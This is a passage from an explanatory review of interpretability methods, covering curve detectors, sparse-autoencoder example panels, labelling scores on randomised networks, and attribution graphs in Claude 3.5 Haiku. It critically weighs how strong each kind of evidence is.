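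Like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about saliency maps, this is a worst-case result. Training may seldom produce the most misleading units, and people in the 2021 experiment predicted somewhat better with visualisations than without them. But a reader cannot tell from the picture whether a particular unit is misleading. The researchers also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the visualisations no longer reflect how its units normally behave. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods.

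### Seven tests of curve detectors

The best-known study to combine visualisations with other methods concerns a family of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, claimed that each unit detects curves facing a particular direction. Curves suited such a study because researchers can easily draw them to order and because so few layers come before these units. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments for the claim. Each one makes some alternative less likely:

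| Test | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations show curves, even when the program has to produce varied images | An equally strong response to something quite different | Weaker responses and the effect of the constraints |
| Photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves, and weaker ones contain imperfect curves | A visualisation unrelated to what the unit meets in practice | A response to something that often accompanies curves |
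| Drawn curves activate a unit at the expected angles | A response that depends on clocks, wheels or other objects containing curves | Shapes that nobody drew |
| As a photograph rotates, one unit's response fades and the next unit's grows | Ten units that detect unrelated things | Angles that no unit covers |
| The weights leading into a unit form a method for detecting curves | A second major cause of activation | The role of many small weights |
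| Later units that use the detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes | A detector that later layers ignore | How much the classifier's answers depend on it |
| A hand-built network behaves similarly | A missing step in the explanation of how the units work | Differences that the comparison did not test |

The drawn curves are especially useful because they are made without the search or constraints used for visualisations. The prediction could easily have failed, but some simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles and rounded them step by step into curves. The unit's strongest response grew as the shapes became rounder, which would be unlikely if it only detected lines at certain angles. But some barely visible changes to a curve altered the response by several standard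 deviations, so calling the units "detectors" overstates how dependable they are.

For the hand-built network, researchers worked out how the units detect curves and then set the weights themselves. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these artificial units approximate the originals across a range of curve sizes and angles. With a wrong explanation, it is much harder to build units that do this than to write a plausible caption. But the comparison used drawn curves, so the artificial units could respond differently from the originals to the textures and colours of photographs.

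The evidence from photographs was less clear. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly one of the units had responded to each. These labels matched strong activations well, but most activations are weak, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the photographs that produced them. When the researchers weighted each photograph by the size of its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

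They suggest the rest are labelling mistakes or cases where noisy images activated the unit. To look for missed curves, they made images of the earlier units that had contributed to each activation, and these often showed subtle curves. They concluded that in such cases the unit seemed to be a "superhuman curve detector". This is possible, but the check was not independent. The images were also feature visualisations, and some of the earlier units detect lines and curves, so an image could show a curve where the photograph has only a vague edge. A better test would be to remove the supposed curve from the photograph and see whether the activation falls.

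Cammarata and colleagues say that they understood the basics of these units at first glance, though the full investigation took months instead of the week they had expected. The later tests largely supported that first impression. One success does not show how often first impressions are right, and in another case a unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads turned out to respond mostly to fur. None of the seven tests involved removing the curve detectors to see whether the classifier got worse at recognising round objects, which is the experiment needed to test Leavitt and Morcos's strongest hypothesis.

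The claim that the family covers every direction also needed revision. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps at some angles and thought "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two directions, helped fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layer and found features that respond to curves at some of the missing angles. Gorton tested these features with the same kind of drawn curves and with photographs sampled at ten levels of activation, not just the highest.

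The autoencoder split one double-curve unit mainly into a feature for each direction and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the total size of the feature activations. The feature for both directions became weaker and the single-direction features became stronger, as expected if the unit had combined two separate features. Gorton presents these as early examples and does not try to show how common such cases are.

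## Example panels used to label features

An example panel shows real text or photographs, so it avoids the invented details of a feature visualisation. But it is still selective, because authors choose which features to print and show only the few examples that activate each one most strongly, out of what may be thousands.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Most recent panels show features from sparse autoencoders. The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, turns a layer's list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list of feature activations, *f*. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds *x* from them:

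*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *f* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant list. Training reduces the sum of two quantities:

(squared error of the rebuilt *x*) + *λ* × (sum of the feature activations)

The second quantity is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Suppose a layer has two units, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (1.2, 1.6) exactly by using the first direction at 1.2 and the second at 1.6, or by using the third alone at 2. Training favours the third direction alone because its penalty is lower, at 2 rather than 2.8. Some designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the most active features.

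*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied this method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and studied one set of 4,096 features most closely. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extracted sets of up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features in the largest set never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

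Features come out of training without names. To label one, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record the feature's activation at every token and print the passages with the highest values. A person or a language model then writes a short description. Researchers usually test the description by giving it alone to a language model and asking which new passages will activate the feature. They report the accuracy of these predictions, or a similar score, as a measure of how interpretable the feature is.

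### How many good panels chance can supply

Choosing which panels to show can make meaningless features look meaningful. Suppose an autoencoder has 30,000 features, all of them meaningless, and 2% have a coherent-looking panel by chance. An author has 600 convincing figures to choose from. Six hand-picked panels are therefore almost no evidence that the features are meaningful, because the author could have found six either way. Particle-picking programs in cryo-electron microscopy create the same problem when they keep only the patches of noise that resemble a template.

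A random sample of panels is much more informative than a hand-picked one. Suppose an author claims that 80% of the features are interpretable and draws 50 at random. About 40 panels should be coherent if the claim is true, but only about one if the features are meaningless and each panel has a 2% chance of looking coherent. Even a small random sample can be strong evidence. Six random panels would all be coherent 26% of the time if the claim were true (0.8⁶), but only about once in 16 billion tries if the features were meaningless (0.02⁶). An author could show the same six panels after hand-picking them, so readers need to know how they were chosen.

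Bricken and colleagues used both kinds of evidence. Their case studies cover features for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. They say they "cherry-picked" these features because they were easier to analyse, which is reasonable for showing that such features exist. To measure how interpretable a typical feature is, one researcher scored a sample of 162 features and neurons blind. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, with anything above 8 meaning "quite interpretable". The blinding guards against favouritism, but one person's scores cannot show whether other people would agree. The researchers also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they fired rarely or never, so the result describes only the other 89%.

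They also put every feature online, with an option to sort them randomly. Templeton and colleagues printed panels drawn from each feature's top 20 inputs, warned that the first features they discussed were not representative, and linked to a larger random set of activations. An open collection lets sceptical readers draw their own sample, just as posted images let Egelman reanalyse the MAVS filament. But readers who browse until they find something striking are selecting examples the same way the author did.

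Other researchers avoid hand-picking features. The forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes scoring the first features in each set, which works as long as their order is arbitrary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of a language model designed to have few active neurons, reports scores for 100 random neurons and shows panels for another 20 random neurons, each at several levels of activation. The average score was 0.87, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary network of the same width and 0.5 for guessing.

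### One neuron, three meanings

The 2% above was invented, and the real rate of coherent panels can be far higher. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured this rate in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, after noticing that neuron 221 in BERT's final layer had different kinds of top examples in different datasets. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". The top sentences from novels showed characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each panel looked coherent, but each would have led a reader to a different label for the neuron.

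To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set. The judges knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set contained top examples or a random draw.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
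| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A pattern is therefore good evidence that the sentences are not a random draw, with a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.14, or about 5.7. But it is no evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than a random direction, because the likelihood ratio for that is 0.80 ÷ 0.82, or about 1. Of 50 random directions, about 41 would have coherent panels, slightly more than the 40 the author in the invented example hoped for. Random sampling prevents authors from picking favourites, but they still need to measure how often a coherent panel appears by chance.

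Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, BERT assigns similar activations to similar sentences, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Second, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences at the edge differ between collections. Third, some people see patterns more readily than others: the six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

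Unusual sentences are also overrepresented in the panels. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of those lists. The illusion persisted after the researchers removed these outliers, so the outliers cannot fully explain it.

Some neurons did have a stable meaning, but a panel from one collection does not reveal which. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In single collections, 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four collections, 1.9% of pairs did, while chance would produce far fewer.

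*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, a 2024 study of neurons that promote one particular next word, offers a partial reply. It argues that such neurons should behave more consistently, and that its panels are more trustworthy because each includes text from at least two different sources. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. It leaves open what these neurons do below their strongest activations.

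### What weaker activations show

If a feature fires 100,000 times in a collection, a panel of its 20 strongest activations shows 0.02% of the cases where it fires. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to respond to one thing in their top examples but to several things at lower activations.

Even their Arabic feature, one of the clearest, is less specific when it fires weakly. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens that activate it above a value of 5, but only 25% of the tokens that barely activate it. Because Arabic is 0.13% of the text overall, a weak activation still makes Arabic about 190 times more likely than usual. But a program that treated every weak activation as Arabic would be wrong three times out of four, and the top examples would not show this.

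Bricken and colleagues reply that a label most needs to be right for strong activations, because they affect the model's output more. That is true of individual activations, but many weak ones could add up. The researchers therefore weighted the examples by activation and found that Arabic script still accounted for most of the total, so the objection does not undermine this feature's label. Researchers have to repeat the calculation for other features, using numbers that a panel does not contain.

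In one study, a blind rater scored examples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation to cover the whole range. For each of several features, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations fitted the label. Strong activations fitted well, and weaker ones less so. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Such weak responses might mean that the feature represents a broader idea, that activation measures the model's confidence, or that the autoencoder separated the features imperfectly.

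A panel also cannot show where a feature fails to fire. The Arabic feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", because another feature responded there. Templeton and colleagues found such failures harder to measure for abstract features, since they would need an unbiased sample of text about the concept.

### Labels from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether labelling scores depend on what a model has learned. They used Pythia, a family of language models with published weights, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size they compared five versions:

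| Version | Weights and input |
|---|---|
| Trained | The finished model |
| Starting point | The model as it was before any training |
| Randomised, word vectors kept | Random weights, except for the learned numbers that represent each token on entry and exit |
| Fully randomised | Random weights throughout |
| Noise control | The finished model, but with fresh random numbers in place of each token every time it occurs |

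In the two randomised versions, the new weights in each part of the network had the same average and spread as the trained ones. The researchers trained autoencoders on some or all layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of text, and drew 100 random features from each autoencoder. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote the labels. In the main test, it then used each label to predict whether marked tokens in a passage activated the feature, a task on which random guessing scores 0.5.

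In the largest model, scores for the trained version overlapped with those for the three untrained or randomised versions, while the noise control stayed near chance. Differences were larger in some of the smallest models. In a large network, a high average score is therefore about as likely whether or not the network has learned anything, so it is almost no evidence that training produced the features.

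The noise control suggests why. A random network still receives the same numbers whenever a word occurs, so an autoencoder can find a direction that tracks that word. Heap and colleagues print a random selection of panels, and many of those from random networks show a single word, such as "papers", "tasks" or "Fest". These features are easy to label and predict, but they reflect the text, not anything the network learned. They also consider whether random layers make their inputs look sparser, and find some support in small artificial networks.

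Several of the automatic labels are much more abstract than the panels justify. In a fully randomised model, one feature's top three examples all highlight the word "Stark", as in Tony Stark or a town called Starkville, but its label describes nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Anyone who read only the label might conclude that the network had a concept of authority. The panel makes that mistake easy to spot.

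Before Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on their one-layer model by shuffling its weights. In the shuffled model, they found many features for single tokens, and others that fired on odd subsets of contexts such as computer code, which they could not interpret sensibly. They concluded that training had created a richer structure. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, and the two studies are compatible because a random network can score well on average without having any of the more complex features.

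### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. It compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds, mainly on Gemma 2, a Google language model with about two billion weights. The first kind kept random decoder directions throughout training, the second let those directions move only slightly, and the third kept a random encoder, which largely fixes in advance what activates each feature.

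The average labelling score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions could move slightly. The next table gives three other measures for the same autoencoder design. The first is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces. The second is how accurately one feature predicts a property of the text, such as its sentiment. The third is whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

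| Autoencoder | Variation reproduced | Prediction from one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Their summary compares the trained autoencoder with the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline is best on all of them. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for prediction and 20 of 30 for editing. Still, the gaps are small, so a good score alone is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

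The restricted decoders are also less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Both restricted decoders also had a fully trained encoder that could learn when each feature should fire.

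An example panel shows when a feature fires, so the fairest baseline for panels is the random encoder. Only about 30% of its features had labelling scores above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder did much better, with an average score of 0.90. But each autoencoder had 73,728 features, so an author using the random encoder could still choose from thousands of good panels.

The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Real models' activations may not be built this way, but the test shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well without finding the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues present these results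 as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

### Abstract and repeatable features

If random networks mostly yield features for single words, a measure of abstractness should separate them from trained ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each distinct token. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

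High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the feature may fire on unrelated tokens. The noise control had high entropy too. In the largest model, though, some features in the trained version had both high entropy and a high labelling score, meaning they fired on many different tokens and a single description still predicted when they fired. This combination is better evidence of learning than either measure alone, although the researchers call the analysis preliminary.

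Another test is whether a feature reappears across training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a direction whose similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all runs, and a smaller group in almost none.

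Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features fire less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

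An unstable feature can still reflect something real. Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. Stability does not show that the model learned a feature, since a direction that tracks a common word might reappear just as reliably in a randomised model. Repeating the 96 runs on such a model would show how much stability can arise from chance and the text alone.

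Researchers can also look for broader features. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes many autoencoder features as "boring" because they concern syntax or particular tokens. One experiment in the issue averaged a model's activations over a whole conversation turn before training the autoencoder. A language model judged the resulting features a better description of the turn than ordinary features 77% of the time. However, the broader features were less specific. The language model could use them to pick the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

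### Changing the feature

Evidence from interventions is stronger because it does not come from the panel. An autoencoder learns only from activations, not from what the model does with them. If changing a feature alters the output as its label predicts, the label has passed a test it could easily have failed. The model became worse at predicting Arabic text when Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

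Setting a feature to ten times its highest recorded value shows that it can influence the output, but is weaker evidence of what it does in normal use. Removing the feature where it fires naturally tests this more directly. The editing results of Korznikov and colleagues are another reason for caution, because nearly random directions did as well as trained ones. Their test involved learning which of the many features to change for each kind of fact, so the selected combinations may have been useful even when single features meant little.

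The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that a panel can reveal little about how a model uses a feature. Two features had similar top examples, both from computer code about the colour green, and both fired when the model read a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other didn't change that answer, but it made the model answer a question about green's numerical colour code with the code for blue.

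The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one averages 0.5. With top examples alone, the model scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it influences improved this to 0.355. There were only ten groups, and they were difficult by design, but in such cases a panel of top examples was hardly better than guessing. This also matters for attribution graphs, which join labelled features and so depend on the labels.

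### What expert labellers add

Language models now write and check most labels, since nobody can read millions of panels. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives a rare direct comparison with experts. Three psychologists and a language model judged the same 723 candidate features. The psychologists voted separately, discussed their disagreements and accepted 138. The model accepted 286, including 103 of those 138.

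The study emphasises that the model found 75% of the features that the experts accepted. But 183 of its 286 choices, or 64%, were ones that the experts had rejected. The two agreed on 70% of candidates overall, which sounds better than it is, because most candidates were poor and two careless judges would often agree to reject them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

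Chance agreement is about 56%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.56) ÷ 0.44, or about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In this case, the experts helped mainly by rejecting plausible features that the model would have kept. The researchers now have a psychologist check the model's labels and refer uncertain ones to a panel of three. If the psychologist sees only the features the model accepted, this check will not recover the 35 good features the model missed.

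Raters agree more when the task is narrower. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated interpretations of 40 features without seeing each other's ratings or the automated score. They agreed on whether to accept an interpretation 92.5% of the time (kappa 0.83), but when they had to assign a more detailed category, agreement fell to 70% (kappa 0.58). On whether to accept an interpretation, each rater also agreed with the automated score for at least 37 of the 40 features.

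Other studies test whether a language model can replace people in applying an existing label. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the labelling test on 30 features, and a language model matched 97.3% of their predictions, although the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that a model passed a statistical test for replacing any of three graduate students, who had matched descriptions to texts for 100 features. The studies support using a model for routine scoring, but they do not show that it would notice what a specialist would, because these people were not experts in the features' subject matter.

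Labellers can also agree closely because they saw the same panel. Experts and language models who saw only the Quora examples for BERT's neuron 221 would probably all have labelled it as related to songs. To find out whether expertise produces more accurate labels, researchers could have experts and a model label the same features separately, then test both sets of labels on new collections of text and at every level of activation.

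## Attribution graphs of language models

An attribution graph joins labelled features with arrows to show how a language model got from a prompt to its next word. Each arrow represents the claim that one feature helped activate another, and an example panel can't establish that claim. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 in two papers, one of which applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They treated the graphs as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in the original model. Later studies added a comparison with random features.

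### From a prompt to a diagram

These language models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers called MLPs process the information at each position. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph in five steps:

1. Researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations at one point, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer's output and to those of all later layers.
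2. For one prompt, they add error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder got wrong, and copy the attention patterns of the original model.
3. A program calculates the influence of each active feature on later features and on the output.
4. The program removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output.
5. The researchers label the remaining features, mostly from example panels, and group related ones into boxes.

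After the second step, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model for that prompt. The researchers added the error nodes to produce this match, so it is not evidence that the two work the same way.

The strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight connecting it to *t*. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 into a "say Austin" feature, while another feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2. The arrows have strengths of 1 and −0.6, so together they contribute 0.4 to "say Austin". Copying the attention patterns is what allows the program to add influences in this simple way.

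Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Ameisen and colleagues relied on trained judgement for the final grouping because none of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groups they needed. The printed diagrams also omit parts they considered necessary but "boring", such as features that recognise a maths problem. They did not measure how much of the output these simplified diagrams explain, so the completeness scores apply to the pruned graphs, not to the diagrams that most readers see.

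### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the main worked example of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answers "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

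The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", and both lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps but also uses a shortcut.

To test the graph, they intervened in the original model, setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

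They then made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the state, because the model could have named many other capitals if the change had merely disrupted it.

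The swap is weaker evidence for the whole diagram, because strong California features might push the model towards "Sacramento" whatever the prompt asks. To check this, researchers could make the same swap in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city, where the two-step account predicts "Los Angeles".

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment was unavoidable. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer had to match the direct effects in the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the diagram to fit the results.

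In another case, Haiku was given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the second line begins, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme. To test this, the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at different positions. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If the intervention had simply forced the model to write "green", it should have worked at other positions too.

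### Successful cases and missing parts

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes and a biased sample. These cases can show that a mechanism occurs in some contexts, but not how common it is. The researchers themselves judged what counted as insight, so the reported fraction may partly reflect the feeling of understanding that Leavitt and Morcos warned about.

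A model may use a mechanism that is missing from its attribution graph. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model might plan only some of its poems, or the transcoder might lack features for some planned words.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, without error nodes, the substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

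The researchers also checked whether the arrows predict what happens when a feature is removed. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Long chains of arrows therefore deserve less confidence than short ones.

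Some prompts produce graphs that omit the main step:

- In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph for the answer "B" showed a feature that marks the correct option. It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on attention.
- In a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.
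- Standard graphs show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining an invented answer may require showing why those features stayed silent.

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Outside Anthropic, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released the software library *CLT-Forge* and used it on GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion weights. Their graphs had a completeness of about 0.95, and about 80% of the influence from prompt to output passed through features instead of error nodes. The graphs still used attention patterns copied from the original model. Such high scores show that features account for most of the substitute's calculation, but the original model may calculate differently.

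Ameisen and colleagues had an unusual chance to check their labels on arithmetic, because they could test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from text examples alone. For example, they had thought a feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

A single intervention can also look like good evidence for a false rule. Haiku normally answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers suppressed features for the final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. If it were following that rule, suppressing features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

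### Comparison with random features

Large changes to many features might redirect a model's answer regardless of what the features represent. Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, using Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights. They grouped features by fixed rules rather than by hand. A language model wrote a few extra prompts about the same concepts, and a program sorted the features into groups by the words on which they were most active across those prompts.

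For the Dallas prompt, the program placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups, including "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". An existing graph labelled by people had 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups had a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the human-labelled groups, though they contained far more features.

Birardi and Paulo then made a graph for each of the 50 states and tried to swap every state for every other, 2,450 pairs in all. For each pair, they suppressed the features of one state and amplified those of the other. As a control, they did the same with random features, matched in number and layer but chosen from outside the labelled groups. They repeated the test with books and their authors, products and the founders of the companies that make them, and paintings and their painters.

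| Subject | Pairs | Labelled groups redirected the answer | Random features redirected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For states, a swap was about 100 times more likely to succeed with the labelled groups than with random features. A second control used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, and succeeded in 4.2% of state pairs. The labels therefore contain information that influence scores do not. Human labels did about as well as automatic ones. In swaps from each of the other 49 states to Texas, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human groups 38, though the human labels covered only the Texas side of each swap.

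These rates describe the best of many attempts. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups and searched for a strength that worked. They also searched over settings for the controls, so the search cannot easily explain the gap. But in some combinations they amplified the features for the target capital itself. When the model then names that capital, the result confirms the features' label, but the model has not used the state as an intermediate step. Only swaps that change just the state group test that step, and the 72.8% figure combines them with the others.

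*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended attribution graphs to FLUX.1, a program that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one stage of this process, not a whole picture. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded. This rule reduces one selection effect, but the cases still came from an exploratory search, so they can't show how often graphs are right.

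In ten experiments, annotators compared pictures generated from the same noise with and without an intervention. They chose from a fixed list of answers and did not know which picture had the intervention. Five experiments had three annotators each, who agreed well (kappa 0.71 to 0.80), and the other five had only one.

One experiment tried to correct FLUX.1's tendency to give an object its usual colour despite the prompt. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features that were active together with the target. The second comparison tests the graph's arrows more directly than a random control does, because the features active with the target were also related to it. The graphs cover only the earlier part of FLUX.1, so the effect also had to persist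 through dozens of unmodelled layers.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass such tests. Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several incompatible circuits can fit the same behaviour. These circuits can differ in where a calculation happens, as in the earlier example with components A and B, or in what its steps are.

For example, suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could do this in at least two ways:

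- Method 1 checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails.
- Method 2 checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

The methods agree on all four possible inputs, so a researcher has to intervene on the computation to tell them apart. If both inputs are 1 and the researcher forces the second check to fail, Method 1 outputs 1 and Method 2 outputs 0. But the researcher must first know which activations hold the result of that check. A large network has many candidates, and each method might seem to fit a different set.

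Attribution graphs can differ in this way even for the same model and prompt. Ameisen and colleagues used the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" to compare their cross-layer transcoder with a set of transcoders, one for each layer. The graph from the per-layer transcoders had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph, which merged them into features in the first layer, is easier to read but hides a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. If the original model contains that chain, the simpler graph is less accurate.

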